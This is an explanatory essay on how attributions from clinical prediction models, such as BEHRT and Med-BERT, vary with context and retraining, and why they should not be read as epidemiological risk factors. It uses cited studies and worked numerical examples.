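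In a model that only adds a fixed amount for each code, such as a logistic regression without interaction terms, a code's contribution to the log-odds is constant. Transformers can learn interactions, which is one reason to use them. If a model has learned interactions, replacing attention with another attribution method will not make a code's score constant. Epidemiologists use the term "effect modification" for a similar pattern in populations.

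### Context in a Danish hospital model

*Development of a dynamic prediction model for unplanned ICU admission and mortality* (Placido, Thorsen-Meyer and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of variation in a model trained and tested on 852,620 patients from 12 Danish hospitals. The model predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die in hospital or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. It uses earlier diagnoses, laboratory results and the words in clinical notes, and the best version updates its prediction every six hours.

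The model is a recurrent network that uses attention to combine the tokens in a record. The researchers explained its predictions with GradientShap, which uses gradients to approximate Shapley values. They stress that a Shapley value describes a feature's effect in combination with the other features present, not in isolation. They write that the same token could be associated with a higher risk in one record and a lower risk in another, "depending on the other tokens with which it co-occurs".

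One example is low creatinine, a laboratory result that would normally raise the predicted risk. It may have no effect on the prediction for a pregnant patient, because the diagnosis codes for pregnancy offset it. This makes clinical sense, since creatinine normally falls during pregnancy.

The example shows an effect disappearing, but not changing sign, which the researchers say is possible. They also give no numbers for the example. Comparing the Shapley values of low creatinine in patients with and without pregnancy codes would be stronger evidence. The researchers do plot the distribution of values for each of the most influential tokens. These values all come from one trained model, so retraining cannot explain their spread. A small part of the spread may be sampling noise, because GradientShap uses random samples and can give slightly different values for the same model and record.

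Attributions can also change sign in transformers. *Real-time prediction of cardiorespiratory deterioration during paediatric critical care transport* applies integrated gradients to a transformer that monitors children on their way to intensive care. A measurement could raise the predicted risk at one moment and lower it at another, so the researchers ranked features by the absolute size of their contributions. This prevents positive and negative values from cancelling out, but it hides the direction of the effect.

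### How retraining changes an explanation

A network's parameters start as random numbers, and training adjusts them in small steps, each based on a random batch of patients. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines both the starting parameters and the batches. With a different seed, the same program and data can produce a different network.

Codes that nearly always appear together give chance the most room. Take the code for long-term insulin use and the code for an insulin prescription. Suppose two trained copies of a very simple model calculate the log-odds of heart failure as follows, where *L* is 1 if the record contains the code for long-term use and *P* is 1 if it contains the prescription:

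copy 1: −3 + 0.7*L* + 0.1*P*

copy 2: −3 + 0.1*L* + 0.7*P*

Both copies give a patient with both codes log-odds of −2.2, a risk of 10.0%. They also agree on the risk for a patient with neither code. If almost every patient in the data has both codes or neither, the copies are almost equally accurate and the data give little reason to prefer one. Yet the code for long-term use contributes 0.7 in copy 1 and 0.1 in copy 2.

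Both explanations are faithful because each correctly describes its own copy, so a better attribution method would not make them agree. Outcomes in more patients with only one of the codes would help show which copy is closer to the truth, because the copies make different predictions for these patients. For a patient with only the code for long-term use, copy 1 predicts 9.1% and copy 2 predicts 5.2%.

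### Experiments with retrained networks

The largest experiment on clinical data is in Yadav and Subbian's *When Attention Fails* (2025). They trained 1,000 copies of an attention-based LSTM (long short-term memory network, a type of recurrent network) on clinical measurements over time, starting each copy from a different random point. The copies were trained to predict death and to sort patients into groups by severity of illness.

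Yadav and Subbian compared the attention weights that the copies gave to the same patient. Each weight applied to one feature at one time, much as an attribution for a medical code applies to one occurrence of that code. They found significant inconsistencies for individual patients. Visual inspection of the distributions showed that the copies' weights were not consistently concentrated on the same features and times.

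With 1,000 copies, one unlucky training run can't explain the inconsistency. But visual inspection doesn't show how the differences between copies compare in size with the differences between patients. Yadav and Subbian also treat the inconsistency as a challenge to the faithfulness of attention. I would be more careful, because two copies can rely on different inputs and each have a faithful explanation, as the insulin example shows. Testing faithfulness requires a check within each copy, such as deleting the most attended inputs.

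These networks were not transformers, so we can't infer from the result how much BEHRT's or Med-BERT's attention would change. Earlier experiments on text had similar results but the same limitation. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) trained LSTMs and convolutional networks ten times each and compared the 20% of items with the most attention. It used the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of items two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. If two copies each select ten codes and six are the same, the distance is 1 − 6/14 = 0.57. The selections were unstable in both types of network. Averaging a network's parameters over the course of training made the selections more stable, so developers can partly reduce the problem.

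The evidence on transformers is more encouraging. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) retrained a BERT text classifier from a different initialization and found only limited changes in the words' relevance scores. However, the researchers repeated only the fine-tuning, so both copies were built on the same pre-trained BERT. Two copies of Med-BERT fine-tuned from one pre-trained model would have the same advantage, but would lose it if the developer also repeated the pre-training. The scores were also less consistent for longer sentences. Scores for hospital records may also be less consistent, because records usually contain many more tokens than a sentence.

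#### Heart tracings

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed figures in *Signal or noise*, using electrocardiograms (ECGs). They trained convolutional networks to recognize nine diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation, with ten random seeds for each diagnosis. The data came from 873,710 ECGs, and the average area under the ROC curve was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

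The researchers then applied 12 attribution methods to all the copies, using the same ECGs. The methods included integrated gradients and several versions of SHAP, but not attention. If the copies relied on the same parts of the tracing, the correlation between their attribution maps should be close to 1, but the mean was 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Even for a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the tracing should matter, the correlation was only 0.57.

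| Attribution method | Mean correlation between copies |
|---|---|
| Guided GradCAM | 0.29 |
| Most methods | 0.41 to 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.82 |

High accuracy does not ensure stable explanations, and methods that don't use attention have the same problem. The values may not apply to medical codes, because neighbouring points on a tracing carry almost the same information. Two copies of a model can therefore use slightly different points while relying on the same feature of the heartbeat.

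Stability can also be misleading. Arends and colleagues gradually replaced one network's trained parameters with random ones. Most methods then produced maps unrelated to the originals, as they should, but SmoothGrad's maps still somewhat resembled them. Part of its agreement between copies may therefore come from the shape of the ECG rather than from what the networks learned. SmoothGrad was nevertheless the best of the 12 methods at finding points that mattered. When the researchers altered the 30% of points it ranked highest, the area under the curve fell to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Because a method can be stable for both good and bad reasons, tests of stability need to be combined with tests of faithfulness.

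#### Measures of agreement

It is hard to compare these experiments with one another because they measure agreement differently. Wiegreffe and Pinter used a third measure for attention weights, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of weights *p* and *q* with the average *r* = (*p* + *q*)/2, it is

JSD = ½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*) + ½ Σ *q* ln(*q*/*r*)

It is 0 when the weights are identical and 0.69 when they don't overlap at all.

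Suppose copy 1 gives diabetes a weight of 0.6, a heart attack 0.1 and a third code 0.3, while copy 2 swaps the weights of diabetes and the heart attack. The correlation between the copies is −0.97, which is almost perfect disagreement. If the third code's 0.3 is instead spread evenly over 298 minor codes, the correlation rises to +0.32, although the copies still disagree just as much about the two main codes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.20 in both cases. In long records, a moderate correlation may show only that the copies agree about which codes are unimportant.

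### Changes to the model's design

Developers also change models deliberately, for example by giving them a new training task or moving the attention layer. Strictly speaking, retraining instability occurs only between models of the same design, but these changes have a similar effect for a clinician because the explanation changes for the same patient.

For example, the three heart failure models in *Trajectory-Ordered Objectives for Self-Supervised Representation Learning of Temporal Healthcare Data Using Transformers* produced different attention maps for the same patient. Two of them, versions of a model called TOO-BERT, had learned to fill in hidden codes and also to tell real histories from ones in which the researchers had swapped codes or whole visits.

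The models predicted heart failure about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.862 with hidden codes only, 0.879 with swapped visits and 0.898 with swapped codes. A developer could reasonably have chosen any of them, and that choice would have determined whether the patient's map emphasized the latest codes or more of the history.

The researchers attribute the difference in the maps to the pre-training tasks. This is likely, because a model can't recognize a swapped visit by looking only at the latest codes. But the figure shows only one map per design, and two separately trained copies of the same design might also have differed. Comparing several copies of each design would settle this. The figure also rescales every head's weights to a 0-to-1 range, although the original weights go no higher than 0.033. A head with nearly equal weights can therefore look as selective as one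 with a clearly dominant weight.

*Time-Guided High-Order Attention Model of Longitudinal Heterogeneous Healthcare Data* (2019) compares how four variants of a model that predicts death weighted one intensive-care patient's diagnoses. Two variants ranked most diagnoses similarly but gave very different attention to 457.8, a code for disorders of the lymphatic channels. The two simpler variants ranked the diagnoses differently altogether. The researchers conclude that the simpler variants had not captured all the relationships in the records. Chance in training could also have produced these differences, and a comparison of one patient and one trained copy of each variant can't rule that out.

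The position of the attention layer determines which attention scores a model produces. *Use of Attention Maps to Enrich Discriminability in Deep Learning Prediction Models* (Carrasco-Ribelles, Cabrera-Bean and colleagues, 2024) compared three positions in recurrent networks that predicted death within a year. The study used primary-care records of 500,000 people over 65 in Catalonia and combined each person's data into yearly values for about 250 features.

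| Attention applied to | Weights for a feature such as diabetes | Area under the ROC curve (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years | None, only a weight for each year | 0.89 (0.002) |
| Years and features separately | One for the whole history | 0.86 (0.08) |
| Features within each year, then years | One for every year | 0.85 (0.07) |

The table gives the best version of each option. A family doctor on the research team found the maps from the more complex networks more clinically plausible, and Carrasco-Ribelles and colleagues argue that developers should weigh plausibility against accuracy. The complex networks' results also varied much more over five rounds of training and testing on different parts of the data, with standard deviations about 40 times as large. Some of those rounds probably went badly, so a plausible map from one round is weak evidence about what the next would produce.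 It would have been useful to compare the maps from all five.

### A crossed check

A developer can separate context dependence from retraining instability by applying several trained copies of the model to the same records. The table uses invented numbers to show what the results might look like for two patients who both have diabetes, hypertension and a code for long-term insulin use. One of them has also had a heart attack. Each number is how many percentage points the predicted risk falls when the code is deleted.

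| Code | Patient | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | No heart attack | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Diabetes | Heart attack | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Insulin use | No heart attack | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Insulin use | Heart attack | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Hypertension | No heart attack | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Hypertension | Heart attack | 5 | 1 | 3 |

In every copy, diabetes has a much larger effect in the patient without a heart attack. For insulin use, the patients differ by only one point within each copy, but the copies differ by up to seven points. Hypertension matters more after a heart attack in copies 1 and 3 but less in copy 2.

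A standard statistical method, two-way analysis of variance, puts numbers on these patterns. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + patient effect + copy effect + remainder

The diabetes scores have an overall mean of 6, and their squared distances from it add up to 100. The patients' own means are 10 and 2. If every score were equal to its patient's mean, the squared distances would add up to 3 × 4² + 3 × 4² = 96, so differences between the patients account for 96% of the variation. The same calculation for copies and for the other codes gives:

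| Code | Patient | Copy | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Insulin use | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| Hypertension | 0% | 5% | 95% |

The remaining variation is specific to each combination of patient and copy. It is the most misleading kind, because within a single copy it looks exactly like context dependence. A researcher with only copy 1 would find that hypertension contributes 1 point in one patient and 5 in the other, and might conclude that a heart attack makes hypertension more dangerous, while a researcher with only copy 2 might conclude the opposite. For the same reason, some of the variation between patients in any study of one model, including the study by Placido and colleagues, might disappear if the model were retrained.

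A copy effect does less harm when comparing the same code between patients. Every copy in the table correctly shows that insulin use contributes slightly more in the patient with a heart attack. But the effect distorts comparisons between codes in one record. For that patient, hypertension ranks first in copy 1, while insulin use ranks first in copies 2 and 3.

A real check would need more than two patients and three copies. With ten copies, as in the ECG study, and 1,000 records, the deletion test takes 20,000 model runs for each code, which is little work compared with training the copies. A few decisions affect the result:

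- **What to retrain.** Repeating only the fine-tuning will probably understate the instability of a pre-trained model. Repeating the pre-training too is expensive, but it covers all the chance involved in building the model.
- **Which copies to include.** A copy that trained badly will have unusual attributions. The developer should set a limit on acceptable accuracy in advance and drop copies that miss it.
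- **How to compare attention heads.** The third head in one copy need not do the same job as the third head in another. Comparing them by number would exaggerate the instability, so the developer has to combine the heads or match them first.
- **How to measure noise.** If the attribution method uses random samples, repeating it on the same copy and record shows how much of the remainder is noise.

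Researchers have done something similar with the attention of transformers on general time series. *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series* (2023) first combines all of a model's attention tables for a sample into one. It then measures the distance between two such tables, *A* and *B*, by adding up the squared differences between their cells and taking the square root:

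distance = √ Σ (*A*ᵢⱼ − *B*ᵢⱼ)²

The researchers compared the distance between different models' tables for the same sample with the distance between tables for different samples in the same model. The models came from different folds, so each had learned from a different part of the data, and the comparison covers differences in training data as well as in the random seed. They considered the attention fairly consistent if the distance between models was lower than, or close to, the distance between samples of a class.

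That standard is too lenient for interpreting one patient's explanation. If attributions for the same patient differ between two copies of the model as much as one copy's attributions differ between two patients, a difference between the patients could easily be due to the copy. The distance between copies should be much smaller than the distance between patients. No crossed check that meets this stricter standard seems to have been published for a transformer trained on medical codes.

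### Changes in the predicted risk

Retraining can also change the prediction that the attributions are meant to explain. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) propose two measures of this change. Both require many trained copies of the model with similar overall accuracy, and their experiments used 100.

The first, empirical prediction interval width, is the width of the range containing the middle 95% of the copies' predictions for one patient. If the middle 95% fall between 0.30 and 0.44, the width is 0.14. The second, empirical decision flip rate, is the share of pairs of copies whose predictions fall on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. If 80 of 100 copies put a patient above the threshold and 20 below, 80 × 20 = 1,600 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, a rate of 0.32.

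Miller and Blume tested small networks and logistic regression on simulated patients, so they knew each patient's true risk. The table gives the average width for patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, with models trained on 500 patients.

| Model | New training sample | New random seed only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.260 | 0.000 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 0.389 | 0.107 |
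| Network with two hidden layers | 0.491 | 0.137 |

All three models were right about 73% of the time or slightly more, so their accuracy does not reveal these differences. This version of logistic regression always reaches the same solution from the same data because its training involves no randomness. In this table, the effect of the random seed in the networks is little more than a quarter as large as that of a new training sample, although the researchers describe the two as comparable. If a hospital retrains its network on new patients, the explanations are likely to change because of both the new sample and the new seed.

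The width for the larger network on new samples fell from 0.491 to 0.154 when the number of training patients rose from 500 to 5,000. Health-record transformers are trained on data from far more patients, but they have far more parameters, and a rare code may appear in only a few hundred records. We therefore can't use the simulation to estimate how unstable these transformers' predictions are.

Instability in the predicted risk does not necessarily change a decision. Miller and Blume also used data from GUSTO-I, a trial of treatments for heart attack in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. Predictions from the copies of the network varied most for high-risk patients, whose predicted risks were usually so far above the treatment threshold of about 0.07 that the copies still agreed on the decision.

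With a method such as integrated gradients, whose contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, the attributions would have to change even for those patients. Suppose one copy predicts a risk of 0.38, another predicts 0.52, and both have a baseline of 0.05. The contributions then add up to 0.33 in the first copy and 0.47 in the second, so at least one code must have a different score. Attention weights would not show this change. An explanation should therefore include how much the prediction changes on retraining. The clearest cases of unstable attributions are patients for whom all the copies predict nearly the same risk but with different attributions.

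## Why an attribution is not a risk factor

Even if every retrained copy of a model gave E11.9 the same score for the same patient, that score would not show how strongly diabetes is associated with heart failure. Papers sometimes treat the two as the same. *Using machine learning to identify frequent attendance at accident and emergency services*, for example, ranks variables by their Shapley values to find what it calls "the risk factors" of frequent attendance. In *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) present averaged attention scores as risk and protective factors for liver cancer, yet being a non-smoker had a positive score in the patient they plotted.

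### The argument

As defined earlier, a risk factor applies to a particular population and comes with stated adjustments. To measure its association with an outcome, a researcher compares people who have the risk factor with people who don't. Researchers often report a risk ratio, which is the risk in the first group divided by the risk in the second. For example, a finding might be that among British adults aged 50 to 80, people with diabetes have twice the risk of heart failure, after adjustment for age and sex. Another researcher can check that finding on new data because it specifies the population, the adjustments and the size of the difference.

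An attribution belongs to one occurrence of a code, in one record, under one trained model. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) classes LIME and Shapley values as local methods, which explain the prediction for a particular patient. An attribution also depends on the baseline it is measured from. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) compares a patient's predicted risk with that of a reference individual, on the grounds that a clinical measurement such as blood pressure contributes to risk only by deviating from its typical value. Baselines vary between studies. Placido and colleagues measured contributions from the average risk in their hospital population, while Du and colleagues measured them from a record of zeros.

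The attribution also changes with context, even when the model and the baseline stay the same, as it did for diabetes in patients with and without a heart attack.

So no single attribution estimates the association. The association has one value for a given population and set of adjustments, but the code's attributions vary within that population, and a single score doesn't show how far it is from the association. A doctor who saw only the 52-year-old's explanation, with diabetes at the top, would form a very different opinion of the disease from one who saw only the 78-year-old's.

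### Associations also vary

One could object that variation shouldn't count against an attribution, because associations depend on context too. A drug may work better in younger patients, and a disease may be more dangerous in smokers. Epidemiologists call this effect modification, and they don't conclude from it that risk factors are meaningless.

Suppose code A raises the risk of heart failure from 2% to 6% in people without code B, while people with B have a risk of 20% whether or not they have A. The risk ratio for A is then 3 in people without B and 1 in people with B. In a mixed population, it depends on how common B is. If A and B are independent and half the population has B, the risks are

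with A: 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 20% = 13%

without A: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%

and the risk ratio is 13 / 11 = 1.18. The table repeats the calculation for other populations.

| Share of the population with B | Risk with A | Risk without A | Risk ratio for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 2% | 3.00 |
| A tenth | 7.4% | 3.8% | 1.95 |
| Half | 13% | 11% | 1.18 |
| Everyone | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |

The risk ratio varies, but every value in the table is for a named population and a named condition. If researchers in one town find 1.95 and researchers in another find 1.18, they can count how many people in each town have B and discover that their results agree.

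The example also shows why adjustment matters. If half the people with A had B, but only a tenth of the people without A did, the risks would be 13% with A and 3.8% without it, a ratio of 3.4. That is higher than the ratio among people with B or among people without B, because part of B's risk now appears to come from A. Reporting results separately for people with and without B removes this distortion.

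The objection is stronger if we treat an attribution as the association only among patients with exactly this record. This works in the example. If a model had learned the risks perfectly, deleting A would lower the predicted risk by 4 percentage points in a patient without B and by 0 in a patient with B, which are the true risk differences in the two groups.

It works less well with other attribution methods. A's Shapley value, measured from an empty record, is also 4 points in a patient without B, but it is 2 points in a patient with B, because A is added before B in half of the possible orders. Neither group has a risk difference of 2 points. A population in which half the people have B does, but only by coincidence, because the Shapley value for a patient with B would still be 2 points in a population where a tenth have B and the risk difference is 3.6.

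The problem is bigger in real records, where usually only one patient has a given exact combination of codes. Twenty codes that can each be present or absent already allow 1,048,576 combinations, and Med-BERT uses tens of thousands of codes. That one patient will either develop heart failure or not, so there is no observed risk to compare with the score. The model bases the score on what it learned from patients with partly similar records. This is a sensible way to make a prediction, but the explanation doesn't show which patients those were or how uncertain the result is. Epidemiologists are normally expected to define the group and give a confidence interval when they report a risk ratio.

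Even in a well-defined group, the cause of the variation may be unclear. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) imagine a study in which HIV infection affects stroke risk differently in smokers and non-smokers. An unmeasured cause of both smoking and stroke could produce the whole difference, in which case giving up smoking would not change the effect of HIV. Similarly, a lower diabetes score in patients who have had a heart attack doesn't show that the heart attack changed how diabetes affects the body.

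### The case for discovery

Some researchers are more optimistic. Li (2022), one of BEHRT's developers, calls the explanation of deep models "an excellent tool for discovering risk factors" in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning for Electronic Health Records*. In an ordinary study, experts choose a few dozen variables in advance, so they can't find a risk factor that nobody thought to include, whereas a transformer reads every code in the record.

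The thesis builds on a heart failure study by the same group. In *An explainable Transformer-based deep learning model*, Rao, Li and colleagues (2021) added drugs and calendar years to BEHRT and trained it on British patients. Of the 100,071 people in the data, 13,050 developed heart failure, and the model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.93.

To explain the predictions, the researchers added random noise to the vector of each diagnosis or drug. An algorithm then looked for the largest amount of noise that each vector could take without much change in the output. A code that tolerated little noise got a high contribution. Noise that weakened a correct prediction carried a larger penalty than noise that strengthened it, so the scores depend partly on direction. When a code appeared several times in a record, the researchers used only its first appearance. For each code, they then calculated

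relative contribution = average contribution in patients with heart failure / average contribution in patients without it

Li reports these values for five established risk factors:

| Diagnosis | Relative contribution | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.37 | 1.28 to 1.48 |
| Ischaemic stroke | 1.29 | 1.09 to 1.53 |
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | 1.18 | 1.11 to 1.24 |
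| Hypertension | 1.08 | 1.03 to 1.14 |
| Diabetes | 1.02 | 0.90 to 1.15 |

All five are above 1, as the researchers expected, although the interval for diabetes includes values below 1. The contributions were generally higher at ages 50 to 60 than in older patients, which matches earlier epidemiological studies.

The result for drugs that treat glaucoma, an eye disease, is more impressive. Their relative contribution was above 1 before 2000 and below 1 afterwards. In the 1990s, doctors often prescribed timolol, which can slow the heart and worsen heart failure, but they later switched to other drugs. The model received all glaucoma drugs under one general code, so it could have picked up this change only from the calendar year and the rest of the record. Changes in who received treatment around 2000 might also explain the pattern, but an expert could easily miss this kind of clue.

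Both works are more careful than the phrase about discovery suggests. They describe their findings as hypotheses that need further studies, and Li places such explanations at the level of association, below claims about what an intervention would do. *Leveraging machine learning with real-world data for hypothesis generation*, a study of Parkinson's disease in farmers, takes the same approach. It states that SHAP values are not epidemiological effect sizes, and its own results bear this out. Some occupational variables ranked above age in predictive importance, yet age usually had the highest hazard ratio among the leading predictors of higher risk. (A hazard ratio compares how quickly an outcome occurs in two groups.)

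A relative contribution isn't an effect size either. The value of 1.37 means that the heart attack code had a 37% higher average score in patients who developed heart failure than in patients who did not. It doesn't mean that a heart attack raises the risk of heart failure by 37%. A risk ratio would compare patients who had a heart attack code with patients who had none, but this calculation includes only patients with the code.

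### What agreement with known risk factors proves

A ranking that puts heart attacks and strokes near the top shows that the model learned something relevant to the outcome and that the attribution method isn't producing random numbers. A method that failed this test would not be worth using, but passing it is much weaker evidence about an unfamiliar code, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a record system has 300 codes, and 30 are risk factors. Researchers already know 20 of these. An attribution method flags 90% of the risk factors and 20% of the other codes.

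| Type of code | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Known risk factors | 20 | 18 |
| Undiscovered risk factors | 10 | 9 |
| Other codes | 270 | 54 |

The method recovers 18 of the 20 known risk factors, but only 9 of the 63 unfamiliar codes it flags are genuine, or one in seven. Agreement with known factors measures how many real ones the method finds. To trust a discovery, we also need to know how often the method flags codes that aren't risk factors, and we can't learn that from seeing familiar names at the top of the list.

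Known risk factors may also be easier to detect. They tend to be common and to have strong effects, which is partly why doctors know about them. Undiscovered risk factors are more likely to be rare, weak or dependent on other conditions.

The choice of patients can make agreement even more likely. Rao and colleagues analysed only the patients for whom the model predicted best, and Li concentrated on confident, correct predictions. This is reasonable because an explanation of a wrong prediction may describe a mistake. But it leaves out many of the patients who contradict the patterns the model learned, such as people with several heart diagnoses who never developed heart failure.

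Simulated data avoid some of these difficulties because the researchers know the true causes. In *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025) simulated 100,000 children from birth to age 16. Each child could experience three types of adverse event, and fixed rules determined who became ill. The team trained several kinds of network, none of them a transformer, and compared the networks' SHAP values with the rules.

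SHAP identified the right causes when the rule was simple, for instance when early losses in the family counted more than later ones. It did worse with a more complex rule, in which a child became ill if one type of event came before another, unless a third type also occurred. One network predicted this outcome almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve (a measure of how well it finds true cases without false alarms) of 99.98%. Yet in the ill child shown as an example, all events of the type that had to come first received negative SHAP values, which would normally be read as lowering the child's predicted risk.

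The network could hardly have predicted so well without using those events, so the problem is probably how SHAP divided the credit. The team shows results for only a few children, and we don't know how often the signs were wrong. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of the common practice of inferring a new risk factor from a very accurate model and a widely used attribution method.

### Codes that reflect treatment

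Even if an unfamiliar code is associated with the outcome, the association may have little to do with the disease or drug that the code names. One common reason is confounding by indication, which occurs when the reason for a treatment also affects the outcome. For example, doctors prescribe blood pressure drugs to people with hypertension, and hypertension raises the risk of heart failure. People who take the drugs may therefore develop heart failure more often than people who don't, even if the drugs lower their risk.

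Rao and colleagues warn against this mistake, but they had to explain nearly the opposite result. Between the ages of 70 and 80, hypertension had a relative contribution below 1, as if it protected older people. They noticed that 74.5% of patients with hypertension took blood pressure drugs, and that these drugs had the lowest relative contributions of all. Because the diagnosis and the drugs often appear together, the drugs may have lowered the diagnosis's relative contribution.

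To test this, they repeated the analysis in patients who were not taking the drugs. The value for hypertension was 1.06 at ages 70 to 75 and 0.98 at ages 75 to 80. This removes the evidence that hypertension is protective, but the confidence intervals (0.82 to 1.37 and 0.78 to 1.23) are too wide to support many other conclusions. Doctors choose whom to treat, so the untreated patients may have had milder hypertension or been too frail for the drugs. Comparing them with treated patients can therefore produce differences that reflect why doctors prescribed the drugs.

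Digoxin, a heart drug, also had a relative contribution below 1. The researchers suggest that the drug may help to prevent heart failure, though they advise great caution about drawing causal conclusions. They treated the low value for hypertension as a distortion instead, because decades of research outside the model had shown that hypertension is harmful, and this led them to look for an error. For an unfamiliar code, there is no such research to prompt a check.

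Chest infections, cough medicines and drugs that open the airways had high scores too. Rao and colleagues offer two explanations. Doctors may have mistaken the symptoms of early heart failure for lung disease, or some of the drugs may have contributed to the heart failure. The model used records up to six months before the first heart failure diagnosis, so an undetected case could easily have produced some of those codes. If the heart failure came first, preventing chest infections would not help prevent it, and the scores can't show which came first.

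### Codes that reflect attention from doctors

A code enters a record only if someone sees the patient and writes it down. People who are ill, or whose doctors are worried about them, get more entries, so the existence of an entry is itself informative. Epidemiologists call this problem informed presence.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured this for 272 laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. They first looked only at whether a doctor had ordered each test, ignoring its result. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that the order alone was associated with survival three years later for 233 of the tests. Patients who had the test were less likely to survive for 211 of these tests and more likely for 22. The 22 include cholesterol tests, which doctors at the hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

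The timing of a test could matter more than its result. The table shows survival after a white blood cell count, which doctors use to look for infection and other diseases.

| Result | Time of test | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high | 4 pm | 91.4% |

Patients with a normal result in the middle of the night did worse than patients with an abnormal result in the afternoon. Doctors rarely order the test at 4 am unless they are worried about someone. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either improved on predictions from age, sex and race.

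A white cell test is a risk factor for death in these hospitals by the definition used here, because after adjustment, patients who had one had 45% higher odds of dying. Using the test in a predictive model is therefore justified. But cancelling it would not prevent any deaths, and the association would probably weaken if the hospitals began testing every patient. An attribution for the test can't separate its result from the doctor's reason for ordering it.

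This has misled researchers before. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients. Researchers first attributed it to the body clock, but later found that more frequent testing of sicker patients had caused at least part of it.

Diagnoses have the same weakness, because a diabetes code records when a doctor diagnosed the disease, not when it began. Costs can also influence who gets a code. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of two fluids for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients who receive albumin, the more expensive fluid, are more likely to get a billing code for sepsis. Among those who receive the cheaper fluid, only the most severe cases get the code. A study that selects patients by this code would therefore make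 albumin look better than it is. The problem may be smaller for models that read only diagnoses, since Agniel and colleagues cite earlier work in which the timing of diagnosis codes had relatively little predictive value.

Selecting patients with long records adds to the bias. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) reports that patients in a severe class of illness had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthiest patients, and drug orders on 6.85 times as many. The Oxford heart failure study required at least ten visits, three years of records and ten different codes, which reduced about four million people to 100,071. An association found in that group may not hold among people who rarely see a doctor.

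Developers can at least estimate how much the pattern of testing contributes to a model's predictions. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a transformer study, does this with control analyses and identifies severity and clinical suspicion as sources of bias in its data.

### Many scores from one model

The scores in an explanation don't all mean the same thing, but readers may assume they do because the codes are listed side by side. Epidemiologists know this error from ordinary regression, where the second table of a medical paper often lists adjusted estimates for every variable in one model. Westreich and Greenland use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading all of these estimates as the same type of effect.

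Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Age and smoking may affect both HIV and stroke, so the model adjusts for them:

log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

If those are the only common causes, β₁ measures the total effect of HIV. But if smoking makes HIV infection more likely, some of its effect on stroke passes through HIV, and β₂ leaves that part out because the model holds HIV constant. Likewise, β₃ leaves out the part of age's effect that passes through smoking and HIV.

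If an unmeasured factor caused both smoking and stroke, a correctly specified model could still give a sound estimate for HIV, but its estimates for smoking and age would be wrong. The HIV estimate would be sound because adjusting for smoking blocks the unmeasured factor's influence. The smoking estimate would include some of that influence. The age estimate would be wrong because age and the unmeasured factor both affect smoking, so they become related among people who smoke the same amount.

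A transformer's explanation is like a much longer Table 2. Nobody chose the other codes as suitable adjustments for diabetes, and some of them are its consequences. Suppose a model predicts

risk of heart failure = 0.05 + 0.01*D* + 0.10*K*

where *D* is diabetes and *K* is kidney disease. The model simply adds the two, so diabetes contributes 1 percentage point in every patient who has it, whichever method computes the contribution.

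Now suppose diabetes causes kidney disease, so that 40% of people with diabetes have it and 10% of other people do. The average risk is 10% with diabetes and 6% without it, a difference of 4 points. The explanation attributes only 1 point to diabetes, because the other 3 come from kidney disease and are attributed to that code. Both figures are correct, but the 1 point compares people with the same kidney status. The 4 points are closer to what a health service needs to know, since preventing diabetes would also prevent some kidney disease. A reader who saw only the attributions would conclude that kidney disease matters ten times as much as diabetes.

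### What a high score can tell a reader

Suppose diabetes has the highest score in the 52-year-old's explanation. If the developer has shown that the method is faithful for this model, her doctor may infer that the prediction depended heavily on that code, given the rest of her record. If the score is a signed contribution, the doctor can also see whether the code raised the prediction and by how much compared with the baseline. This helps the doctor check the prediction. If the diabetes code is a clerical error, the doctor has good reason to distrust the predicted risk. If the top code is instead a test that her clinic orders for everyone, the model may be treating routine care as a sign of illness.

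A researcher who sees a high score for the same code in many patients may infer that the code was useful to the model in those records and may be worth studying. The study has to start again from a question, with a defined population that includes people without the code, an outcome, a starting date and adjustments chosen for that code. Ideally, it would use data from another health system, where doctors have different testing and coding habits.

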